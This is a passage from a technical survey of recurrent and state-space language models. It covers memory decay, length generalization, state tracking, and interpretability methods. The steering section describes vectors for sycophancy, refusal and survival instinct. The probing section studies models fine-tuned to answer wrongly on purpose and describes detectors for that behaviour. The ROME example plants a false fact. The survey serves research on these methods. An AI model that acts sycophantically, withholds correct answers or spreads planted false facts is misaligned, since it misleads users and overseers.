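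The researchers then used activation patching, copying the step sizes of the ten digits from a run with the extra word into a run without it. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the first run, and copying in the other direction lowered it. Multiplying the same ten tokens' step sizes by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100 per cent or close to zero. In the unmodified models, the layers most important for storing the number often came too early. Without the extra word, a linear classifier could reliably pick out the right entry from a token's vector only after nearly ten layers, and the step sizes did not reflect this until several layers later.

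This is good causal evidence that gates control what enters the state. It is weaker evidence about slow directions, because the patched tokens were the ones being stored, whereas how long the number survives depends on the step sizes of all the later tokens.

In layers that use versions of the delta rule, eigenvalues at single tokens can also mislead when the eigenvectors are not orthogonal. *KDA+* (2026) points out that the erase step of Gated DeltaNet-2 can amplify parts of the state although none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1 in magnitude. For example, if the key is (0.8, 0.6) and the erase gate selects only its first entry, the resulting matrix has rows (0.36, 0) and (−0.48, 1). Its eigenvalues are 0.36 and 1, but it lengthens some vectors by about 12 per cent. *KDA+* proposes a symmetric erase step to control the growth.

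### The spectrum of a trained Mamba-2

In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) plotted the eigenvalues, computed as exp(−A) with A written as a positive number, for all 48 layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model. Values near 1 and near 0 appeared side by side throughout the model. Lu and colleagues interpret the values near 1 as long-term memory and those near 0 as local processing.

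However, a token's actual retention factor is exp(−Δ_t A), which equals the plotted value only when the step size Δ_t is 1. A head plotted at 0.5 has a time constant of 1.4 tokens at a step size of 1 and 144 tokens at a step size of 0.01. Since each head computes its own step size, the order of the heads in the plot may not match their order by actual retention.

Lu and colleagues also derive how large the state becomes on long texts, assuming that the transition matrix is constant. For a single entry with eigenvalue λ and independent writes of mean zero and variance 1, the variance settles at 1/(1 − λ²). This is about 5 for λ = 0.9, 50 for 0.99 and 500 for 0.999, so the slowest directions come to dominate the size of the state. Their formula also makes the state vanish as the eigenvalues approach zero, which cannot be right for the recurrence they start from, because an entry with eigenvalue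 0 still holds the latest write.

The table lists the largest state norm and the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter model on PG19, a collection of books. The last two columns show the effect of multiplying either Δ or A by one constant per layer, calibrated on 20 texts of the relevant length.

| Text length (tokens) | Largest state norm | Perplexity, unmodified | Perplexity, Δ scaled | Perplexity, A scaled |
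|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 161 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 4,000 | 166 | 10.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 8,000 | 876 | 25.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 16,000 | 1,241 | 115.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 32,000 | 1,202 | 634.3 | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| 64,000 | 1,243 | 1,479.5 | 27.5 | 4.7 |

The state norm and perplexity both jump between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. After 16,000 tokens, the norm levels off but perplexity keeps rising, so the size of the state cannot fully explain the increase in perplexity. However, part of the later increase may come from averaging over more late tokens.

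Scaling A changes only how fast the state forgets, whereas scaling Δ also changes how much each token writes to the state. That may be why scaling A works better here, although scaling Δ worked better for the original Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters at 32,000 tokens. Calibration cuts perplexity by more than half even at 2,000 tokens, where the unmodified model works normally. It would be surprising if 48 constants improved a trained model that much, so the columns may not be fully comparable.

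Lu and colleagues mostly borrow the vocabulary of slow directions. They use the spectrum to choose which parameter to adjust, but they do not identify what any slow direction stores or show that particular directions cause the failure.

### Which tokens the state loses

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting by testing what text one can recover from the state. They ran frozen Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters on texts of 4 to 256 tokens, then trained a second copy of each model to reconstruct the text from the final state. For the smallest model, the overlap between original and reconstruction, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 66.6 at 256.

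In reconstructions of news texts, numbers were omitted most often, at 50.8 per cent for the smallest model and 22.7 per cent for the largest. Among names, those of organisations were omitted most often, at 35.8 and 12.3 per cent. The smallest model's overlap score for 256 random numeric tokens was 0.5. Reconstructions of texts in African American Vernacular English were also less accurate than those of matched texts in Standard American English, with scores of 59.7 and 65.3 at 256 tokens.

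Rarity may explain part of this pattern. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for each distinct determiner, such as "the". The link with rarity is a correlation across parts of speech, and Hossain and colleagues could not check whether it holds for dialects.

Slow decay is unlikely to cause these losses. A direction with a time constant of 1,000 tokens keeps 77 per cent of its content over 256 tokens, whether that content came from a number or a determiner. Weak writes or interference between similar keys seem more plausible, but a reconstruction study can't distinguish between them, and some errors may come from the decoder itself. The study also leaves unclear where in a text the losses occur. Its main text reports that early tokens go missing up to six times as often as late ones, while a figure caption reports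 more errors at later positions.

One result resembles the older analysis. When the text was a single token repeated many times, the decoder usually recovered the token but not the number of repetitions if there were more than four. This would be expected if repetition drives the state to a fixed point, because the count would then be reflected only in the state's distance from that point, which shrinks as the token repeats. Hossain and colleagues did not measure this distance, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

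### States never seen in training

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose the "unexplored states" hypothesis to explain why models with a stable recurrence still fail on long texts. Training normally starts each text from a zero state and stops after a fixed number of tokens. According to the hypothesis, a longer text leads the recurrence to produce states that the rest of the model was not trained to process.

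Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that the standard deviation of the state in a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters almost doubled between tokens 2,048 and 8,192, and that only a few heads were responsible. In a perfect integrator with independent writes, the standard deviation would exactly double over that stretch, because it grows with the square root of the number of writes. The drift is therefore about what very slow heads would produce. But Buitrago Ruiz and Gu selected the heads for their drift and did not establish that these heads had decay factors close to 1.

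They also measured how much early tokens affect a prediction by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the beginning of the text. In the models that failed, removing tokens thousands of positions back changed the prediction substantially.

To test the hypothesis, they trained released Mamba-2 models for 100 further steps, about 0.02 per cent of the original training budget, with non-zero starting states. The largest had 1.3 billion parameters. They compared four kinds of starting state:

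| Starting state | Result on texts of up to 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Random noise of fixed size | Slight improvement at 370 million parameters, failure at 780 million and 1.3 billion |
| Noise matched to each head's mean and variance | Large improvement at 370 and 780 million, failure at 1.3 billion |
| Final state from an unrelated text ("state passing") | Success at all sizes |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Success at all sizes |

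The intervention worked better the more closely the starting states resembled real ones, as the hypothesis predicts. With 500 steps, state passing extended the range of some models from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. It also worked for the original Mamba, for gated linear attention and for a small RWKV-6 model.

### An over-full state

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that models fail on long texts because they never learn to forget. If the state is large relative to the training texts, it can hold everything in them, so the model has no need to learn to discard anything. On longer texts, old associations then pile up and interfere with new ones. This would explain why released Mamba-2 models fail to retrieve even a recent five-digit number from texts of more than 16,000 tokens, whereas a model that forgot properly would lose only older information.

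They measured how much of the first token each head still held. In one layer, three of the eight heads they show retained over 99.7 per cent after 8,000 tokens, which corresponds to a time constant of at least 2.7 million tokens. The model did better on long texts when they made it forget faster, without retraining it. One version of this change multiplied every retention factor by 0.9999, which limits time constants to 10,000 tokens, and reduced the writes by a quarter.

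This finding comes closest of all to an analysis of slow directions in the older sense. Chen and colleagues located specific slow components, measured their retention on actual text and tested the effect of changing the forgetting rate. They did not work out what the slow heads store, although doing so was the most informative part of the sentiment studies.

They also trained models of several sizes on texts of different lengths. The training length needed for robust forgetting grew linearly with state size, and they estimated from a linear fit that the 370-million-parameter model needs roughly 60,000 tokens.

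### What separates the two accounts

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Longer training texts would help under either one, and both groups found that the failure develops with extended training, as overfitting would. Faster forgetting reduces interference, but it also keeps the state closer to the range seen in training. Chen and colleagues themselves describe the failure as a change in the state's distribution.

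Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's further training of the 370-million-parameter model is harder to reconcile with a limit set by state size. They repaired the model without changing its state size, using windows of 2,048 tokens, far below the 60,000 that Chen and colleagues' line requires. State passing does make the effective history longer than one window. Each window starts from a state left by an earlier one, except for a 10 per cent chance of starting from zero, so in a long training run a state has been through about ten windows on average, or 20,000 tokens, which is still well short of 60,000.

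Starting from an unrelated text, or from noise, may help partly by teaching a model to forget, because the starting state is useless. That would fit the over-full account, and the influence of distant tokens did fall after state passing. But starting states from the same text, where the earlier content is useful, worked equally well. After fine-tuning with matched noise, the 780-million-parameter model also retrieved a five-digit number perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens, so it had not simply learned to discard the past.

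The retrieval test also counts against the idea that models fail because their state is full. Its filler repeats the same few sentences, so a longer text contains hardly any more information, yet the released models still fail on it. Repeated writes can accumulate and drown out the number the model has to retrieve, but the problem then is their total size rather than a lack of room. A large state isn't harmful in itself, since state passing made some heads' states larger while making the model work.

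The two papers give different training lengths for the released Mamba-2 models: 8,000 tokens in Chen and colleagues, and 2,048 in Buitrago Ruiz and Gu. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because Gu is one of Mamba-2's developers and the perplexities in *Mamba Modulation* already rise sharply by 8,000 tokens. If so, the three slow heads kept nearly everything for about four times the length of a training text.

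In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) varied state size and training length separately. Their small Mamba models read randomly placed patches of a drawn character and then reconstructed the image. Performance collapsed at about four times the length of the longest training sequence, regardless of state size, and Rathjens and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of state size that Chen and colleagues reported. The result favours training length as the main factor, but it does not refute a claim about Mamba-2 on text, because the experiments used images and the original Mamba with only eight blocks.

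The same experiments suggest that training length affects how fast the state forgets. Rathjens and colleagues showed their models one image and then another. After 8,192 patches of the second image, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches reconstructed only the second, while one trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of the first. They inferred this difference in forgetting from the reconstructions and did not measure eigenvalues.

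On present evidence, unexplored states better explain why these models fail on long texts, and heads that hardly forget are a likely reason the states drift so far. One could test this directly by limiting the time constants of only the slowest heads and checking whether both the drift and the failure disappear.

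## Flips, rotations and the tracking of discrete states

A slow direction can store a quantity, but some tasks require a layer to store which of several discrete states a process is in and update it as tokens arrive. This is called state tracking. The simplest case is parity, where the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and must output after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

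A layer whose state is a single number can compute the parity of a bit string of any length. The state starts at 1, each 0 leaves it unchanged, and each 1 multiplies it by −1. The final state is 1 if the string has an even number of 1s and −1 if it has an odd number.

A state whose eigenvalue lies between 0 and 1 cannot track parity over a long string of 1s. Suppose each 1 applies h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + 1. Starting from 0, the state moves through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 towards its fixed point at 2. The correct answer alternates between odd and even, but the state keeps moving in one direction by ever smaller steps, which become too small for a 32-bit number to register after about 25 tokens. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 would let the state count the 1s, but the count would grow without limit, and the readout would have to distinguish odd from even for every number the count might reach. A negative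 eigenvalue flips the sign of a component, but the component still fades quickly if the eigenvalue's magnitude is well below 1. At −0.455, the bound for the released RWKV-7 models, ten flips shrink a component to 0.04 per cent of its original size.

### Attractors correct errors and flips preserve them

Older recurrent networks handled such tasks differently. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes nonlinear networks that learned to recognise regular languages, the sets of strings a finite automaton can recognise. Noise during training pushed the neurons into saturation. The hidden states then gathered in a few separate clusters, and each input symbol moved the network from one cluster to another. These networks worked on strings several orders of magnitude longer than those in training and always recovered from small random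 disturbances.

A miniature version for parity applies h_t = tanh(2h_(t−1)) at each 0 and h_t = tanh(−2h_(t−1)) at each 1, where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. Its two parity states are about 0.957 and −0.957. In the table, both this unit and the linear one start at 0.7, which is too low.

| String read so far | Linear state | Linear error | tanh state | tanh error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
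| (none) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.258 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.885 | 0.072 |
| 11 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.944 | 0.014 |
| 110 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.955 | 0.002 |
| 1101 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.957 | 0.0004 |

The tanh unit corrects the error within a few tokens, and the linear unit carries it along forever. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that every exact linear tracker has this weakness. For parity the proof takes two lines. Reading 1 twice must return each parity state to itself. If the two-token update is h → Ah + b and it leaves both c_even and c_odd unchanged, subtracting one equation from the other gives

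A (c_even − c_odd) = c_even − c_odd

So A has an eigenvalue of 1 in the direction that separates the two states, and an error in that direction keeps its full size. This also follows from the fact that a single linear layer cannot have several separate attractors. Adding decay does not help, because it pulls the two states together as fast as it shrinks the error. A second layer cannot repair the first layer's state either, because its output does not feed back into the first layer.

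An overwrite, by contrast, has an eigenvalue of 0, which erases old errors together with the old content, so a linear layer gets a clean state whenever the text assigns a new value. The layer cannot clear errors this way while it must carry an old value forward.

### Three cups

Researchers use the word problem for a group to study harder cases than parity. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation from the set. Each token represents an operation, and after each token the model has to output the combined effect of all the operations so far.

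Three cups in the order A B C can be rearranged by two operations, "swap the first two" and "swap the last two". Applying the first operation and then the second gives B A C and then B C A. Reversing the operations gives A C B and then C A B. There are six possible arrangements, and the model has to track the current one. Counting modulo 6 also involves six states, but the order of the additions does not affect the result.

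Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that neither S4 nor Mamba can solve this problem for five objects on texts of arbitrary length. The proof covers models with any fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It depends on a widely believed conjecture about circuits. Transformers have the same limitation. The "illusion" is that an SSM carries a state, as older recurrent networks do, but the state doesn't help it solve this problem. The threshold is five objects because permutations of three or four objects break down into a series of counters modulo 2 and 3, and permutations of five do not.

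That result did not explain why these models fail even at parity. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that a finite-precision linear recurrent network cannot solve parity for arbitrarily long inputs if all its eigenvalues are real and non-negative. Their proof also covers DeltaNet, whereas an earlier one covered only diagonal layers such as Mamba. The argument resembles the one for stacked layers under a repeated token. On a long string of 1s, each layer in turn stops changing, to within finite precision, while the correct answer keeps alternating.

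They repaired the models by widening the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. In Mamba they replaced each decay factor s with 2s − 1, and in DeltaNet they doubled β_t. After this change, no transition matrix can lengthen a vector, so the recurrence remains stable. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256 symbols. The table gives the best score from three runs, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

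| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba, [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Mamba still does badly at arithmetic because a diagonal layer with real eigenvalues, even negative ones, can alternate between two values but cannot cycle through three. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that is not a power of two, such as 3, requires complex eigenvalues, either in a single transition matrix or, in higher layers, in a product of several transition matrices.

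### Building permutations from reflections

DeltaNet with the doubled β_t can swap two cups in one token. When β_t = 1, its transition matrix I − 2kkᵀ is a reflection. Suppose the key is k = (1, −1, 0)/√2 and the state is h = (a, b, c). Then k · h = (a − b)/√2, and subtracting 2(k · h)k from h gives (b, a, c).

Rotating three cups from A B C to B C A takes two swaps. The matrix for this rotation has a pair of complex eigenvalues, which a product of two reflections can have but a single reflection cannot. A permutation that moves k objects needs at most k − 1 reflections, so a layer that applies four reflections per token can solve the five-object problem exactly, although computation grows in proportion to the number of reflections. Grazzi and colleagues also prove that a stack of such layers can recognise any regular language, though in the worst case the number of layers in their construction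 grows exponentially with the number of states.

Their experiments on five objects match this count of reflections. When the tokens included only swaps, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the original range failed on sequences slightly longer than the training length of 32. With arbitrary permutations, no model processed a whole sequence of more than 30 tokens correctly. When they spread each permutation over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range remained accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations.

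The effect on language modeling was small. Grazzi and colleagues trained both versions of DeltaNet with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The wider range gave slightly worse perplexity on validation text but better perplexity on code and mathematics.

### What positive eigenvalues can still do

Ordinary text rarely requires tracking arbitrary permutations of five objects. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four levels, each corresponding to a kind of assignment in a computer program. For each level, it trains Gated DeltaNet models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tests them on up to 64,000.

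| Level | Example | Proven for positive eigenvalues | Trained, positive eigenvalues | Trained, eigenvalues down to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | x = 4, never changed | All problems | Perfect | Perfect |
| Aperiodic | x = 4, later x = 2 | All problems | Perfect | Perfect |
| Soluble | x = x + 5, modulo some number | Some problems | Perfect | Perfect |
| General | Swap x and y | Open | Fails just beyond the training lengths | Works to about ten times the training lengths |

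The proof for the second level uses only holding (β_t = 0) and overwriting (β_t = 1). The Krohn–Rhodes theorem implies that stacks of such memory cells can solve every aperiodic problem. Gated DeltaNet with eigenvalues down to −1 can solve the problems at all four levels.

Grazzi and colleagues' theorem assumes exact multiplication, but rounding can produce alternation. This reconciles the theorem with the third row, which seems to contradict it because parity is a soluble problem. If the key is (−0.8, 0.6) and β_t = 1, the transition matrix has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), with eigenvalues 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, the state (0.12, 0.15) moves to (0.1152, 0.1536) and stays there. If the layer rounds every product to two decimals, the state alternates between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16).

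This is a valid counterexample, but it probably doesn't describe what the trained models do. They may add up the increments and let the readout compute the remainder, which works until the total exceeds the available precision. The benchmark does not distinguish between these explanations.

Models trained on ordinary text did much worse. Olmo Hybrid, whose recurrent layers allow eigenvalues down to −1, scored about 90 per cent on aperiodic problems but no better than chance on general problems, even short ones. Its architecture makes a solution possible, but these tests did not detect one after training on text.

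### How long a trained tracker lasts

Chung and colleagues measured how the errors from their theorem build up. A small error that is always in the same direction accumulates like a bias in an integrator. If two states are one unit apart, a readout that picks the nearer state fails once the error reaches half a unit. At a drift of 0.001 per token, this happens after about 500 tokens.

The models had one or two layers and were trained on sequences of up to 60 tokens. Each was scored by the greatest length, up to 1,000 tokens, at which its accuracy was still at least 90 per cent. The table gives the better result of the two depths for some of the models.

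| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Permutations of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | Did not learn |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Mamba-3 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Gated DeltaProduct (several delta-rule steps per token) | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Linear network with a gate set by the token | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| tanh network | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

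Parity is a lenient test because an error in a flipping state changes sign along with the state, and the two states are far enough apart to leave plenty of room for it. On the permutation task, the error in most linear trackers grew too large for the spacing between states. The sequence length at which these trackers failed correlated strongly (r = 0.87 on logarithmic scales) with the length at which the spread among hidden states for the same arrangement reached half the distance between neighbouring arrangements.

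In a more direct test, Chung and colleagues added noise to the hidden state at token 20. The tanh network reduced the disturbance by several orders of magnitude within tens of tokens. In the Mamba variants, the disturbance shrank only through general decay, and the token-gated linear network amplified it. The token-gated network still tracked permutations for 1,000 tokens, so the theorem does not set a length at which a linear tracker must fail. The table reports results for the best configuration and random seed, which gives little evidence of how reliably training finds these solutions.

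Functions such as the maximum or minimum worked as well as tanh, but rescaling the whole state to a standard size failed. These results support the idea that the GRU in *M²RNN* tracked permutations for longer than the linear networks because it corrected errors.

### Mamba-3 as a damped oscillator

Mamba-3 has complex eigenvalues, so each token can rotate pairs of state entries through an angle that depends on the token. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, compare this to a weight on a spring. They call the two entries of a pair H and P. If one token shrinks the pair by a factor ρ and turns it through an angle θ over a step of length Δ, the continuous motion that produces the same result is

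H′ = −aH − νP

P′ = νH − aP

with a = −ln ρ / Δ and ν = θ / Δ. Differentiating the first equation and using both to eliminate P gives

H″ + 2aH′ + (a² + ν²)H = 0

which is the equation of a damped oscillator. Its damping ratio is a/√(a² + ν²), which is below 1 whenever the angle is not zero. In physical terms the system is underdamped: it swings back and forth while its swings die away. A critically damped system returns to rest as fast as possible without swinging, and an overdamped one creeps back more slowly. The equation holds within one token, since the next token sets new values of a and ν.

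The derivation restates what Mamba-3 already does, but it suggests a useful experiment. A system with the same two coupled entries can have real eigenvalues, so the oscillation can be removed while keeping the coupling. Liang and Song trained all three kinds of system on strings of up to 160 tokens and tested them on strings of 224 tokens. Scores are scaled accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Parity | Sum modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
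|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 (underdamped) | 100 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| Critically damped variant | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Overdamped variant | 3.3 | 0.6 | 81.6 |
| Mamba-3 with fixed angles | 4.1 | 0.9 | 25.5 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.0 | 0.8 | 49.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 36.8 |

The first two columns match the theory's predictions. Without oscillation, every eigenvalue is a positive real number. With fixed angles, the state turns by the same amount for a 0 as for a 1, so the total rotation depends only on the length of the string. The arithmetic column is harder to interpret. The overdamped model does fairly well without any rotation, and the critically damped one does far worse than Mamba-3 with its rotation removed, so something besides oscillation must affect these scores.

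Liang and Song also found that, in one pair of entries from the parity model, a 0 turned the state by 0.50 degrees and a 1 turned it by 179.51 degrees. In a pair from the modulo-3 model, the angles were 0.21 and 119.78 degrees. These angles are close to ideal, but their errors illustrate the problem that Chung and colleagues describe. If parity depended only on the pair from the parity model, a run of about 184 ones would leave the state 90 degrees off, halfway between "odd" and "even".

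### Rotation in language models

Whether rotation matters for ordinary text is a separate question. Liang and Song trained Mamba-3 models with and without it on 100 billion tokens, in contexts of about 2,000 tokens. Models with rotation had lower perplexity on the PG19 books at every length from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, both at 187 million and at 444 million parameters. Results on LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks, were mixed:

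| Measure | 187M, no rotation | 187M, rotation | 444M, no rotation | 444M, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-E average | 9.76 | 9.53 | 10.61 | 13.22 |
| Average on standard benchmarks (%) | 43.63 | 43.43 | 50.18 | 51.08 |

At 444 million parameters, the gain came mainly from coding and from tasks with worked examples in the prompt. Scores on the two synthetic tasks fell, from 5.96 to 3.57 and from 7.19 to 5.95. At 187 million parameters, rotation also raised perplexity on a set of difficult mathematics problems. These results are modest evidence that rotation helps with long texts, since they cover only two model sizes and the scores were low throughout.

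Removing rotation from already trained models had a much larger effect. In released Mamba-3 models with 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and Song set the rotation angles to zero in groups of neighbouring layers. Recall of facts changed little and occasionally improved, but accuracy fell sharply on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage from its wider context. When they removed rotation from every layer of the standard version, perplexity on PG19 rose from 21 to 68 at 2,000 tokens and from 21 to 851 at 64,000.

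One reason may be that rotation limits how much the state accumulates. If every token writes the same vector u and the state keeps 99 per cent of its content at each token, the state grows to 100 times the size of u. If the state also turns by 10 degrees per token, successive writes partly cancel and the state levels off below 6 times the size of u. In the released models, removing rotation made the states larger and aligned old content more closely with new writes.

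But much of the damage from removing rotation comes from a mismatch between writing and reading, since the model rotates both keys and queries. Liang and Song removed rotation only for the last 100 tokens of a 64,000-token text. Perplexity rose to 186 when they removed it from the keys, to 251 when they removed it from the queries, and only to 43 when they removed it from both. Models trained without rotation also learn to predict long texts and stay stable on them, so the 1.5-billion-parameter models depend on rotation because they learned with it.

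Mamba-3's eigenvalues show that it can track parity, and the interventions show that the released models use their rotations when predicting text. Neither result shows whether those models use the rotations to track discrete states. The angles could serve mainly to encode how far back a token is, as rotary position embeddings do in transformers, and neither LAMBADA nor PG19 would distinguish between these two uses.

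## Reading, editing and steering the recurrent state

A layer's eigenvalues and gates show how it can store information, but not what a trained model stores in it. To find that out, researchers read the model's activations, or change them and observe the effect on the output. Most of their tools come from work on transformers and act on the residual stream, which recurrent models also have. In recurrent models, researchers can also read or change the hidden state.

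In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, the residual stream has 2,560 numbers at each token position. Each of the 64 layers also carries a hidden state of 81,920 numbers from token to token. Edits to the two behave differently. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to one layer's state after token t and leaves the text unchanged. After k more tokens, that state differs from the original by

A_(t+k) ⋯ A_(t+1) v

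Researchers can calculate exactly how fast an edit to a layer's state fades before testing what the edit does, because the layer's transition matrices do not depend on its own state. An edit to the residual stream has no such simple formula, since it changes the gates and writes of every layer above. Researchers studying the state can use these dynamics or treat the state like any other activation vector.

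### Steering Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) of the research group EleutherAI ran the first broad test of transformer interpretability tools on these models. Using chat versions throughout, they compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer pretrained on the same dataset, and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 with Llama 2 of the same size.

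They first used steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They took multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct, and paired an answer that shows the behaviour with one that does not. The steering vector is the average difference between the residual-stream vectors at the two answer letters. They multiplied it by a factor, usually between −3 and 3, and added it at one layer.

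Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (hallucination). It had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 for some behaviours, but more consistently from layer to layer. Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because their state compresses the past, but these results do not show this. The figures use the best layer for each factor, which makes steering look stronger in all four models.

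State steering applies the same method to hidden states. It worked in both recurrent models, and combining it with ordinary steering had a slightly larger effect than either alone, though smaller than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that ordinary steering already changes what the layers write to their states, so steering the states as well partly repeats that change.

Even if the two edits were independent, their combined effect would fall short of the sum of their separate effects, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If each edit alone raises a probability from 50 to 65 per cent by adding to its log-odds, both together raise it to 77.5 per cent instead of 80. This shortfall is small, so their explanation remains plausible for effects of this size, although they did not test it by measuring how ordinary steering changes the state.

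They also steered RWKV's output. They computed the difference between the states after "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to the state once, just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs. RWKV wrote the story in French. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every generated token.

A single edit could affect a whole story in two ways. Part of the vector may lie along directions that decay slowly and survive until the end. Or the vector may last only long enough to produce a few French words, after which the model continues in French because the text is already French. RWKV-5 has fixed decay rates, so the weights alone determine how much of the vector is left after any number of tokens. Paulo and colleagues relied on the state's persistence but did not measure it or report this calculation.

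### Predictions and hidden knowledge in the residual stream

Paulo and colleagues' other tools read activations without changing them. The logit lens passes a middle layer's residual vector directly to the model's output layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and offset trained for that layer. In three Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and in a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer. Its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers. In Mamba's early layers, the lenses mostly returned the input token, because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict the next token.

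In a third experiment, Paulo and colleagues looked for knowledge that a model does not state. They fine-tuned versions of Mamba and BTLM to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes, simple linear classifiers, to read the correct answer from the residual stream on easy Alice questions, then tested them on hard Bob questions. The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

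| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

BTLM averages 0.71 on contrast pairs in the paper's detailed results. The paper's summary gives 0.52, which exaggerates the gap with Mamba because it is the score on a single task, squaring numbers. With the corrected average, Mamba leads by 0.01 to 0.07. Detectors that flag when a model is answering as Bob did better in BTLM, scoring 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba.

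Linear probes therefore work about equally well in the two architectures. Neither the probes nor the lenses used the hidden state, and Paulo and colleagues left extracting knowledge from it to future work.

### Locating and editing facts in Mamba

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of similar size. They began with activation patching, running a model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and on the same prompt about Pelé. They then copied an activation from the first run into the second to measure how far it restored the answer "basketball".

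Across 400 facts, residual-stream vectors had strong effects at two sites, as in transformers: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the later layers.

In a transformer, researchers can patch the attention module and the feed-forward network separately. Mamba's blocks have neither, so Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the outputs of the recurrence, the gate and the whole block, each over ten neighbouring layers. The recurrence output had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention in transformers. No component matched the transformer's feed-forward networks, which have strong effects only at the early site.

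They then edited facts with ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats a weight matrix as an associative memory. ROME adds an outer product to the matrix so that, for example, the key for "Emmanuel Macron" returns a value that makes the model call him president of England. The arithmetic resembles a write to the state S in linear attention, but ROME changes the trained weights, so the edit affects every text the model processes. A good edit also holds for rephrased prompts and does not change facts about other people.

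Across 2,000 such edits, changing any of the block's three projection matrices could give good scores in a range of early to middle layers. Editing the output projection worked best overall. Edits to the input projection in early layers generalised poorly to rephrased prompts, and edits to the gate projection failed abruptly at some middle layers.

Sen Sharma and colleagues used a Jacobian, as the fixed-point method does, but took it across layers rather than time steps. They replaced the computation from the subject's residual vector to the answer with a linear approximation, averaged over five examples. This approximation retrieved more than half the facts correctly for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

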